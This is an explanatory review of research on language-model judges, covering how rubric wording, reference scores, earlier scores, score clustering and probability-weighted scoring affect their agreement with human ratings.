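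These effects are small. A correlation of about 0.5 from 2,000 to 3,000 responses has a standard error of around 0.015, so changes of 0.01 mean little. The clearest result is that putting the highest score first helped or did almost no harm, except for Qwen3-8B on FLASK. Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge, was also the most affected by the changes. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend deliberately unconventional formats, such as letters or a reversed order, but the human scores only weakly support this, at least for letters. GPT-4o agreed slightly better with people on both datasets when the descriptions were shuffled, although Li, Dou and colleagues conclude that shuffling tends to hurt every judge.

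A constant shift in the scores doesn't change a correlation, so the paper also compares how often each judge used each score on FLASK. Order and labels had little effect on these frequencies, again except for Qwen3-8B.

### Scored examples and earlier scores

Reference answers and scored examples are supposed to show a judge what the scores mean, but the numbers in them could also influence the score the judge gives.

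Li, Dou and colleagues tested the effect of the reference answer's score on FLASK by changing it from 5 to each of the lower scores. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the lower-scoring answers and checked each other's work against the score descriptions. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to it. A reference with a score of 5 did not pull scores toward 5. DeepSeek-V3, which had given more than half of all responses a 5 without a reference, gave lower scores with this one. The judges' agreement with people mostly rose with the reference's score and was highest at 5.

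This experiment changed the quality of the reference answers along with their scores. A reference that scores 2 is a bad answer, so it gives the judge less information about what a good one should contain. The results support using top-scoring references, but they don't show whether judges were following the number or comparing the response with a poor answer.

The best evidence on scored examples comes from essay marking. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) edited only the judge's prompt and compared the judge's scores with existing human ones. They used Kendall's tau, which compares how often two raters put a pair of texts in the same order with how often they put it in opposite orders. The original guidelines for overall essay quality contained 10 to 18 scored essays. Cutting these to three (one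 high, one medium and one low) lowered GPT-4o's tau on a set of argumentative essays from 0.437 to 0.387. Llama-3.1-70B's tau barely changed, from 0.576 to 0.571.

The rubrics for separate qualities, such as organization and word choice, had no examples. Huynh and colleagues added three scored essays and some further context. In both versions the judge rated each quality in a separate request. On the argumentative essays, GPT-4o's tau rose by 0.05 to 0.11 on all five qualities, while Llama's stayed the same or fell by up to 0.04. The same additions can therefore help one judge without helping another, though it is unclear how much of the change came from the examples and how much from the context, since both were added together.

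A number can also end up in a judge's prompt by accident, because software that sends a revised answer back for rescoring may leave the previous score in. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured the effect of such scores with eight models and 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality. (In psychology, "anchoring" is the pull of a number seen beforehand. It is unrelated to the "anchors" that describe scale points.) Some prompts contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. Others added that the answer was a revision, and a third version also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The experimenters drew this score at random from below 4 on the 0–5 scale. Of 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

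Adding all the details lowered the average score by 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The drop was between 0.23 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and under 0.1 for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

All the earlier scores were low, so the experiment didn't test whether a high one would raise a judge's score. It's also unclear how much the particular number matters. For one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 put a probability of 0.93 on a 5 when it saw no earlier score, but almost 1 on a 4 whether the earlier score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. For one summary, though, its average score rose by about 0.27 points for each point added to the earlier score. Telling GPT-4.1 that the creative-writing text was a revision, without giving a score, lowered its average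 from 5.00 to 4.80, so the earlier score can't account for the whole drop from 5.00 to 4.36.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two remedies on the summary, but neither reduced the original drop of 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 when the prompt told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and 0.63 when it required step-by-step analysis. The instruction to disregard earlier judgments worked better on 219 marketing messages that another model had classified correctly. Adding a wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy against human labels from 76 to 68 percent when the prompt lacked this instruction. When the prompt included it, accuracy was 74 percent with or without the wrong label.

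None of this directly tests the effect of scored examples. A careful judge might reasonably treat an earlier score for the same answer as evidence, but an example's score is not evidence about the new text. Still, the FLASK results show that some judges drift towards the score of another answer, so three examples that all scored 2 or 3 could pull scores down. Choosing examples from across the scale, as Huynh and colleagues did, at least avoids pulling scores in only one direction.

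### Detailed anchors and rewritten codebooks

A direct test of anchors would have a judge score the same texts with no anchors, with anchors only at the ends, and with every point described, then compare each set of scores with human scores. Such tests are scarce, and developers disagree about what they would show. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, some earlier studies suggest that judges' scores may correlate better with human scores when the prompt names only the criterion. Salamandra's developers described every point anyway because they wanted to know what each score meant. For some criteria, five descriptions required distinctions too fine even for human experts, so they used two levels.

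More detail can help only if the judge's verdict depends on it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) kept medical conversations and replies fixed and reversed the criterion, which should flip every pass-or-fail verdict. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict on only 16.8 percent of replies written by Gemma and 32.2 percent of those written by LLaMA. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand.

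Qwen2.5-7B is small and dates from 2024, but newer judges can make a similar mistake. Under one criterion in Han and Kim's preliminary checks, a reply passes only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that contained only follow-up questions. Haiku gave the pass after correctly explaining that the reply failed the rule. This was a single invented case, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

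*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether better wording brings judges' scores closer to people's. It starts from the codebooks (instructions and score descriptions) that human annotators had used for stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot answers. Many of the descriptions were vague. For example, the codebook for story complexity described a 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements".

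The method uses human scores to work out what such descriptions meant in practice. A reasoning model rates each text up to 16 times, writing out its reasoning, and the software keeps the first attempt that matches the human score. A language model then turns a sample of these attempts into step-by-step instructions. For each score, the software also extracts short criticisms from up to 50 attempts and groups similar ones. A model uses the most typical criticisms to write a new description of that score. In the rewritten codebook, a story that gets a 2 has few elements, and they are "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected".

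Zhang and colleagues wrote two versions of the new codebooks, one from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and one from gpt-oss-120b's, and tested them on Claude-4-Sonnet, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Averaged over the judges and eight rating tasks, tau with human scores rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with the first version and 0.341 with the second. The mean squared error fell from 2.03 to 1.65 and 1.78, respectively. On a five-point scale, the typical error fell from about 1.4 points to 1.3, so a judge's score was still a poor guide to the score a person would give.

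Part of this experiment comes close to a direct test of anchor detail. On three tasks, Zhang and colleagues rewrote only the score descriptions. Tau rose from 0.303 to 0.380 for how engaging a story was and from 0.166 to 0.185 for the factual consistency of summaries, but only from 0.354 to 0.359 for the correctness of chatbot answers, where new instructions raised it more (to 0.374). The new descriptions were more detailed, but they also contained information taken from human scores, so it is unclear which of these helped.

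Han and Kim rewrote criteria without using human scores. Their procedure breaks each criterion into clauses, finds the ones on which five judges disagree most, and has Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. The judges were Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, all recent models. On SummEval's news summaries, this raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges by 0.069, while clarifying an equal number of other clauses had almost no effect. But the judges' tau with the human experts changed by −0.007 (95 percent interval −0.037 to 0.021). Agreement with people didn't clearly improve on medical conversations or knowledge-based dialogue either.

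The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues also rated SummEval summaries, but their gains in tau for consistency and fluency were not statistically significant. Their significant gains were on essays, chatbot answers and, with one of the two codebooks, story engagement. In Han and Kim's study, wording in general seems to have had little effect on how well judges ranked summaries. Six versions of the criteria, including the original human guidelines and the G-Eval prompts, all gave a tau between 0.48 and 0.52.

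Han and Kim's study is also the only one of these experiments in which most of the judges were models released in 2026. The studies of range, order, labels and scored examples all used older judges. Stronger models were generally less sensitive to order and labels, so those effects may well be smaller now, but that is a guess. The effect of an earlier score is harder to predict, because it was large for two of the strongest judges tested and tiny for some of the weaker ones.

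Access to human scores may explain why one kind of rewriting helped more than the other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges' scores were closest to people's when a description referred to something visible in the text, such as verbosity in HelpSteer2. The researchers suggest that other descriptions depended on what the raters knew from elsewhere. For instance, raters judged English learners' essays against other learners' essays. On these descriptions, every language-model judge erred in the same direction. The judges may have lacked the raters' conventions, but shared training or a reluctance to give top scores could also produce that pattern. If the conventions were missing, an editor given only the judges' disagreements cannot supply them. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then settling their meaning with the original annotation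 instructions or a small set of human scores.

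## Measurements of score clustering

Clearer wording can't bring out the differences between texts if a judge gives nearly all of them the same score. Early reports of this clustering came from long scales. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 100 and counted 64,000 of the scores. Most lay between 70 and 100, and the models hardly used the range from 1 to 60. The models gave 90 and 95 far more often than nearby scores such as 92, and other multiples of 5 also produced peaks. In *CBEval* (2024), models that graded student essays from 1 to 100 also favoured multiples of 5, but their most common grade was 65. Survey respondents show a similar preference when they can write any number.

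A longer scale adds fewer distinctions than its number of points suggests. Stureborg and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure GPT-4's agreement with SummEval's experts. Tau was 0.339 on a 1–5 scale, 0.428 on 1–10 and 0.383 on 1–100. The 1–5 scale did worst partly because whole-number scores leave many summaries tied. Averaging ten sampled scores per summary breaks such ties and raised tau on the 1–5 scale to 0.397. On the 1–10 scale, averaging lowered tau to 0.389, perhaps because the sampling required a higher temperature.

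### How to measure clustering

The easiest measures are the share of texts that get the most common score and the number of different scores a judge uses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies replacing one version of a judge with the next, treats a judge as degenerate when a single score makes up more than half of its output. This check can supplement a common test of whether a judge separates good texts from bad ones, which divides the gap between the two groups' scores by the spread within each group. When a judge nearly always gives the same score, that spread is close to zero and the result is erratic. In one case, the test needed at least 40 items to detect a collapsed judge reliably, but 32 were enough with the check added.

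*Kurtosis* describes the shape of the whole distribution. With $d_i$ for the distance of score $i$ from the judge's average over $n$ texts, it is

$$K = \frac{n\sum_i d_i^4}{\left(\sum_i d_i^2\right)^2} - 3$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0, and a distribution with a tall peak and a few scores far from it has a high kurtosis. The table compares the measures for four invented judges, each of which scores 100 texts from 0 to 9.

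| Scores given | Share of commonest score | Values used | Standard deviation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of each | 10% | 10 | 2.87 | −1.2 |
| 50 sevens, 50 eights | 50% | 2 | 0.50 | −2.0 |
| 91 eights, one of each other score | 91% | 10 | 1.39 | 16.1 |
| 98 eights, two threes | 98% | 2 | 0.70 | 45.0 |

The third judge uses every value but still gives nearly every text an 8. The second judge has the lowest possible kurtosis, although it gives all 100 texts one of two neighbouring scores. Kurtosis depends heavily on the few scores far from the peak, and it is undefined for a judge that gives only one score, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Kurtosis is therefore safer to read alongside the share of texts that received the most common score.

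### Before and after tuning

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, investigated whether clustering comes from the tuning that follows a model's initial training. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and, in many cases, to give the kind of reply that people prefer. They compared four small open models from 2023 and 2024 before and after tuning: Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

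In the main task, models rated machine translations on a scale from 0 to 9 with anchors only at the ends. There were 1,000 translations for each of seven language pairs, and each model scored each translation ten times at temperature 0.7. The researchers discarded replies that weren't numbers, moved any number outside the range to the nearest end, and averaged the resulting scores.

Before tuning, the score distributions differed between models and language pairs. After tuning, the scores for most pairs clustered around 8, with very similar distributions, although the human scores for those pairs were distributed quite differently. The exceptions were translations from Nepali and Sinhala into English, where the tuned models' distributions differed from each other and the scores did not cluster around one value. Sato and colleagues suggest that the tuning data contained less of these languages.

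The effect was strongest for English–German, where the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48. The last two columns give the Pearson correlation with those scores.

| Model | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

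(For tuned Qwen, the paper gives 4.21 in two tables and 21.05 in a third. The second figure is identical to Llama's and is probably a misprint.)

Results for the other language pairs were more mixed. Across all seven pairs, kurtosis rose with tuning in only 15 of 28 comparisons (all seven for Gemma, five for Mistral, two for Llama and one for Qwen). On a second task, rating corrections of English and Japanese grammar, it rose in all 12. Some of the falls may be due to kurtosis being a weak measure of clustering. Tuned Llama's kurtosis for Romanian–English was −1.45, lower than a perfectly even spread would give, which could mean that its scores formed two clumps.

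Despite the clustering, the tuned models were usually better judges. Their scores correlated more strongly with human scores than the untuned models' scores did in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons (the four exceptions all involved Gemma) and in 8 of the 12 grammar comparisons. Untuned models often fail to follow the instruction, and a judge that is partly guessing will spread its scores widely.

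Across models and datasets, higher kurtosis went with lower correlation with human scores, with a coefficient of −0.60 on both tasks. Sato and colleagues conclude that developers without human scores could use kurtosis to choose between judges. Four models are weak evidence for that advice, and some of the relation may come from the texts being scored. The human scores for English–German had the highest kurtosis of the seven language pairs, and when most translations are about equally good, any judge will find them hard to rank. Still, among the four tuned models on that pair, more clustering always went with lower correlation, from Gemma with the most clustering to Qwen with the least.

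Sato and colleagues also checked which English–German translations received the score each model gave most often. For three of the four models, these tended to be the more predictable sentence pairs, meaning those to which a language model assigns higher probability, but the correlations were weak (−0.19 to −0.31). There was no relation for the fourth model, Gemma.

The comparison can't show which part of the tuning is responsible, because the developers do not publish all their tuning data and methods. It also doesn't cover the much larger models that now do most judging. Larger models can be poor at telling texts apart too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) classes two of its judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, as "low-discrimination".

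A judge's scores may also depend on the digits themselves. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests this by numbering the levels of a scale in reverse, so that a low number means a good answer, and converting the scores back afterwards. If a judge used only the descriptions, its converted scores would agree with its original scores as closely as scores from a repeat of the original prompt do. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement after reversal was never higher than that baseline, and reversal affected every judge to some extent. This is consistent with a preference for particular digits, but a tendency to give high numbers to good answers would produce the same result.

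### Attempts to spread the scores out

One remedy for clustering is to raise the temperature. Sato and colleagues tried 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, and higher temperatures reduced kurtosis, most of all for the models whose scores clustered most. Correlation with human scores didn't rise steadily with temperature. On English–German it peaked at 1.0 for Gemma and at 0.7 for the other three models, and very high temperatures could lower it.

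Their second remedy recalibrates the distribution. It gives less weight to scores that the judge overuses and more to those it neglects. If $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the sampled scores for one text, $p(y)$ is how often the judge gives score $y$ overall and $q(y)$ is how often people give it, the corrected score is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}\, y_i}{\sum_i \frac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}}$$

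Suppose a judge gives an 8 to 60 percent of texts and a 6 to 10 percent, while people give an 8 to 30 percent and a 6 to 20 percent. Each 8 then has a weight of 0.5 and each 6 a weight of 2. A text with eight 8s and two 6s among its ten samples has a plain average of 7.6 and a corrected score of 7.0. But a text that gets an 8 all ten times stays at 8 whatever the weights, so the method cannot separate texts that always get the same score. It also requires enough human scores to estimate $q$. Because it works on sampled scores, it suits models that do not provide the token probabilities needed for a probability-weighted score.

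On English–German, recalibration lowered every model's kurtosis. Mistral's fell from 52.92 to 3.39, but its correlation with human ratings also fell, from 0.198 to 0.147. Llama's correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.380, while Gemma's and Qwen's barely changed. The loss was larger on the English grammar corrections, where Llama's kurtosis fell from 3.51 to 0.99 and its correlation fell from 0.180 to 0.021, so its scores were almost useless despite being less clustered.

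The third remedy is to change the range in the prompt. Each cell gives the kurtosis, then the correlation with human scores.

| Task and model | 1–5 | 0–9 | 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, Gemma | 71.79 / 0.05 | 128.17 / 0.08 | 87.45 / 0.14 |
| English–German, Mistral | 11.95 / 0.22 | 52.92 / 0.20 | 42.00 / 0.21 |
| English–German, Llama | 10.19 / 0.27 | 21.05 / 0.35 | 23.96 / 0.33 |
| English–German, Qwen | 6.87 / 0.34 | 4.21 / 0.38 | 5.28 / 0.37 |
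| English grammar, Gemma | −0.58 / 0.45 | 1.03 / 0.43 | 5.38 / 0.44 |
| English grammar, Mistral | 1.95 / 0.33 | 8.49 / 0.25 | 12.09 / 0.33 |
| English grammar, Llama | 0.73 / 0.25 | 3.51 / 0.18 | 2.24 / 0.18 |
| English grammar, Qwen | 2.13 / 0.35 | 2.20 / 0.37 | 4.63 / 0.30 |

The 1–5 scale had the lowest kurtosis in seven of the eight rows, but the best or joint best correlation in only four. Sato and colleagues consider range the most promising of their remedies and advise tuning it for each model and task. The evidence for this is modest. With 1,000 translations, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so many of the differences in the upper half of the table could be due to chance. Gemma's best result, 0.14, is still very poor. Picking the best of three ranges will also show some improvement even if range makes no difference, unless the chosen range is then tested on a separate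 set of texts.

### Managers use few grades too

People have long complained that human raters cluster their scores too. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) collected published distributions of employee ratings from firms with five-point scales in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*. Managers very rarely used the bottom two grades and gave the largest share of employees either the middle grade or the one above.

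Rilke and Sliwka then had GPT-5-mini rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies. The prompt gave only the executive's name, the company's name, and a scale from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding"). About 60 percent of the executives got the midpoint, "Meets Expectations", and almost none got a 1.

On such a scale, a shortage of low grades proves little, since most of the executives may have met expectations. A second prompt ruled out this explanation by defining each grade as a fifth of the group, with 5 for the best 20 percent and 1 for the worst 20 percent. The model gave a 2 to 3.4 percent of the executives and a 1 to 0.2 percent. With about 500 companies, 0.2 percent is one executive, in a grade meant for about 100.

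Some of this may not be bias. A rater who knows little about an executive and wants to avoid large errors should choose the middle grade, and so would use the extremes less than the definition implies. But ignorance doesn't explain why the average grade was 3.57 when the instruction implies 3. Rilke and Sliwka suspect, but did not test, that the model grades leniently because people seldom write harshly about leaders in the texts it learned from.

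Rating several executives in one prompt spread the grades out, but the average also rose, by 0.14 points for groups of three and 0.11 for groups of five. Even in groups of five, only 0.8 percent got a 1.

GPT-5-mini could use the whole scale when it had more information. In a second experiment, Rilke and Sliwka generated job applications of deliberately different quality. When the grades were defined as fifths and each prompt contained five applications, the model came quite close to the required distribution. In a third experiment, it rated crowdworkers from noisy but objective evidence of their performance. Human raters had been lenient with the same workers when the rating determined a bonus. The model was more accurate than the human raters and was not lenient, whether or not it was told about the bonus.

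The model therefore resembles managers in how it tends to grade. No managers rated the same 500 executives, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have given any particular executive the same grade.

### Good texts and missing answers

Clustered high scores may only mean that the texts are good. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a study of judging in several languages, tests this directly. Its judges gave compressed scores to reference translations and summaries, which are supposed to be good. A subset of the judges then rated translations and summaries that systems had produced for AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages. For every judge in the subset, these scores were lower on average and more spread out.

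The same explanation may apply to *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), where a DeepSeek judge rated the coherence of 960 replies and gave 872 of them the maximum score of 100. Language models rarely write incoherently, so many of those scores may be right, but they leave very little variation to compare. They may also make the judge look more consistent than it is. The judge gave identical scores to 193 of the 195 pairs of replies that had the same question and the same text, but a judge that nearly always gives 100 would do that anyway. The other two pairs differed by 10 and 20 points, even though the judge ran at temperature zero.

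Scores can also crowd together because the judge lacks the information to tell which answers are right, and changing the temperature or range doesn't supply it. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated correct and incorrect answers from 1 to 5. Without the solution, they gave correct answers 3.91 on average and incorrect ones 2.32. When the prompt included the solution, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, which widened the gap from 1.59 points to 3.30.

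### False effects at the end of a scale

Clustering is especially damaging in audits of judge bias, many of which compare two changes in score. For example, an audit might test whether a judge rewards a confident tone more in one model's answers than in another's. The auditor writes a plain and a confident version of every answer and measures how much the confident tone raises each model's scores. Subtracting one model's gain from the other's gives a *difference-in-differences*, and a result other than zero looks like bias.

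Suppose the judge has no such bias, and a confident tone makes every answer seem one point better. The weak model's plain answers get 2s and 3s in equal numbers, and the strong model's get 4s and 5s. In the confident versions, the strong model's 4s rise to 5, but its 5s can't rise because the scale stops at 5.

| Average score | Plain | Confident | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
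| Strong model, if the scale had no top | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Strong model, on the 1–5 scale | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The auditor finds that confidence raises the weak model's score twice as much as the strong model's, but the whole difference comes from the limit at the top of the scale. This error can also make a real bias appear reversed. If the judge added two points for the strong model and one for the weak, the strong model's measured gain would still be 0.5, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that confidence helps the weak model more.

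A judge that never scores above 4 has a ceiling at 4, even if the printed scale goes higher, and one that avoids the lowest score has a higher floor than the printed scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chat models encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, by subtracting scores in control conversations from scores in matched test conversations. The second of its two judges, for example, rarely gave a 0 and treated replies that kept their distance from the user as merely neutral. The control conversations averaged 0.289 with the first judge and 1.207 with the second. Of 24 planned tests, 22 were significant with the first judge and 12 with the second, and the effects for both Claude models turned negative with the second. The order of the chat models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98), so the ranking is much more reliable than the size of the effects.

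Subtracting scores is risky even when they don't cluster at either end of the scale, because the steps of an ordinal scale may be unequal. For this reason, Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, considers the usual difference-in-differences method inappropriate for ordinal ratings.

An auditor can check whether the scale's ceiling explains a result. Kapetanovic and colleagues, who found that showing a judge an earlier low score lowered its new score, checked this for 160 combinations of model and text. The drop tended to be larger for texts that started near the top, but texts that started lower also lost 0.227 points on average (95 percent interval 0.098 to 0.343), so the ceiling can't account for the whole effect. An auditor can also leave out the judges that are worst at telling texts apart. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*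 excluded two such judges, and the effect of naming a text's supposed author stayed about the same or grew slightly.

Statistical models can also account for a scale's upper limit. A *Tobit* model treats a score of 5 as "5 or more" and estimates the average change as if the scale continued past 5. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied a Tobit model to survey answers about policy from people, some of whom had first seen personalised AI-generated scenarios. In the first of two studies, fewer than 1 percent of answers to the main question were at the top of the scale, and the estimated effect was 0.12 without the Tobit model and 0.13 with it. In the second, the scenarios raised the share of top answers by 7 to 11 percentage points on every question, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones.

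The correction has to assume how the scores would be distributed past the limit. This assumption is reasonable when a tenth of the scores are at the top, but when 872 out of 960 are at 100, the estimate would depend mostly on it. A standard Tobit model also doesn't correct for clustering at 8 out of 9, because those scores are not at the end of the scale. Auditors can avoid much of the problem by choosing texts whose scores fall well inside the judge's usual range, where they can rise or fall.

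## Probability-weighted scores: the mathematics and the tests

A judge that writes an 8 for almost every text may still assign more probability to 9 for some of those texts and to 7 for others. A probability-weighted score uses these differences, which are lost if the software records only the digit. G-Eval, the 2023 method that reused SummEval's definitions in its prompts, adopted such scores for two reasons. One digit often dominates a judge's output, so the scores vary little and correlate poorly with human scores. Judges also tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt allows decimals, which leaves many texts tied.

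### From token probabilities to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the position in the judge's reply where the score appears.
2. Read the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to each permitted score $k$ at that position.
3. Divide each of these probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. Multiply each score by its rescaled probability and add the results.

In symbols,

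$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad s = \sum_k k\,q_k$$

The third step is necessary because the model also gives some probability to tokens that are not scores, such as a word or a line break. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.72 to a 4, 0.18 to a 5 and 0.10 to everything else. The weighted score is 4.2 with the third step and 3.78 without it. The probability given to other tokens differs from text to text, so leaving out the step lowers some scores more than others.

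Suppose a judge's score distribution is (4: 0.8, 5: 0.2) for one response and (3: 0.3, 4: 0.7) for another. Greedy decoding gives both a 4, the most likely score, but their weighted scores are 4.2 and 3.7.

### When to report the mean, the median or the mode

Which number is best to report depends on the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a person's score $X$ for a text follows the judgment distribution, with mean $\mu$. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty for reporting $s$ is

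$$E[(X-s)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + (\mu - s)^2$$

The variance does not depend on $s$, so the mean is the best choice. If the penalty is the absolute error, raising $s$ a little brings it closer to the scores above it and further from those below. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above $s$, so the median is the best choice. If only an exact match counts, the best choice is the most likely score, the mode.

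With the distribution (2: 0.40, 3: 0.25, 5: 0.35), the three rules give three different answers:

| Score reported | Chance of a mismatch | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (mode) | **0.60** | 1.30 | 3.40 |
| 3 (median) | 0.75 | **1.10** | 1.80 |
| 3.3 (mean) | 1.00 | 1.19 | **1.71** |

All of this assumes that the judge's probabilities match the true chances of each human score, but the way a model produces tokens doesn't guarantee that. For example, a judge may put a probability of 0.99 on a 4 when half of all people would give the text a 3. In that case, the mean is no closer to the human scores than the mode. Only a comparison with human judgments can show whether weighting helps.

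### How much the mean gains over the mode

Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi made that comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. They tested the judges on pairs of responses with a known human preference. They took 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which all the human raters agreed. A judge earned one point for preferring the right response, half a point for a tie and nothing for preferring the wrong one.

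The judges worked in three formats. They scored each response separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or said which was better. They used each format with and without writing a short explanation first. With RewardBench split into its four categories, this makes 120 comparisons between the mean and the mode, and the mean was more accurate in 92. These comparisons are far from independent, because the same judges and questions recur throughout. The table shows the size of the gains when the judge scored each response separately, giving accuracy in percent first with the mode and then with the mean.

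| Judge | RewardBench, no explanation | RewardBench, explanation first | MT-Bench, no explanation | MT-Bench, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 → 88.0 | 85.1 → 87.4 | 80.5 → 83.2 | 81.9 → 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 → 79.3 | 69.6 → 72.7 | 71.9 → 81.5 | 74.9 → 78.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 → 72.1 | 60.4 → 63.8 | 66.2 → 74.0 | 59.5 → 62.6 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 → 75.2 | 64.3 → 64.6 | 73.5 → 81.6 | 72.5 → 72.1 |

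Nearly all the gain comes from breaking ties. When the models scored without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 percent of the RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35 percent. On those pairs, the mean was higher for the right response 72 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 percent for Llama. Since a tie already counts as half correct, this should add about 0.17 × 0.22, or 3.7 percentage points, for GPT-4o and 0.35 × 0.19, or 6.7 points, for Llama. The actual gains were 4.0 and 7.1 points. On pairs where the most likely scores differed, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

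GPT-4o's results for longer lists fit this explanation. When it ranked six or seven responses directly, with no ties possible, the accuracies of the mean and the mode were within a point of each other on all three datasets.

Lengthening the scale to 1–99 made GPT-4o's modes tie slightly more often (20 percent), because the probability gathers on multiples of 5. In one condition, a multiple of 5 received a probability of 0.036 on average, and a neighbouring number only 0.002. Rounding the mean to a whole number produced far fewer ties on the long scale, 3 percent of pairs against 16 percent on the short one. The unrounded mean's accuracy fell from 88.0 to 86.7 percent on the long scale for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3 percent for Llama.

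The gap between two weighted scores can also indicate how divided people are. Wang, Zhang and Choi turned each method's output into a predicted preference between 0 and 1 and compared it with the average human vote on all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs. The mean squared error was 0.145 with GPT-4o's mode and 0.097 with its mean, and Llama's figures were similar. The mode can only predict a win, a loss or a tie, so it is bound to do badly when the vote is split. Graded predictions, such as those from the mean, can also serve as soft preference labels in training.

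Weighting does not always help. *Which is better?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) had two open models rate SummEval's news summaries and compared the digit the model wrote, the weighted score, and the average of 20 sampled scores. The table gives Kendall's tau between each of these and the human scores, first for Orca-7B and then for Orca-13B.

| Prompt | Digit as written | Weighted score | Average of 20 samples |
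|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from the human guidelines | 0.347 / 0.447 | 0.330 / 0.421 | 0.324 / 0.400 |
| Adapted from G-Eval | 0.286 / 0.384 | 0.293 / 0.385 | 0.269 / 0.353 |

With the better of the two prompts, the plain digit did better than the probability-weighted score for both models. A likely reason is that there were few ties to break, since each summary's score was the average of four separate whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, which can take 17 values. The paper's weighting formula also doesn't renormalize the probabilities, so probability on tokens other than the rating digits may have distorted the weighted scores.

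### Marking down for risk

A mean of 4 can come from a judge that is sure of a 4 or from one that hesitates between 3 and 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried scores that prefer the first. Their *risk-averse mean* subtracts the lower semi-deviation, which measures only the spread below the mean:

$$s_{\text{risk}} = \mu - \sqrt{E\left[\max(\mu - X,\,0)^2\right]}$$

The score for the distribution (4: 0.8, 5: 0.2) falls from 4.2 to 4.02. The score for (3: 0.3, 4: 0.7) falls further, from 3.7 to 3.32, because that distribution includes a 30% chance of a 3.

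Without explanations, the risk-averse mean was more accurate than the plain mean on RewardBench, by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. On MT-Bench it was 0.2 points better for GPT-4o and 0.1 worse for Llama. These small differences are a weak basis for a rule. A cruder version scores each response by the first percentile of its distribution, so that even a 1 percent chance of a low score pulls the result down. It was 5.3 points more accurate than the median for Llama on MT-Bench, but 0.3 points less accurate for GPT-4o on RewardBench. Much of its advantage probably comes again from having fewer ties, since Llama's medians tied on 40 percent of the MT-Bench pairs and its first percentiles on 23 percent.

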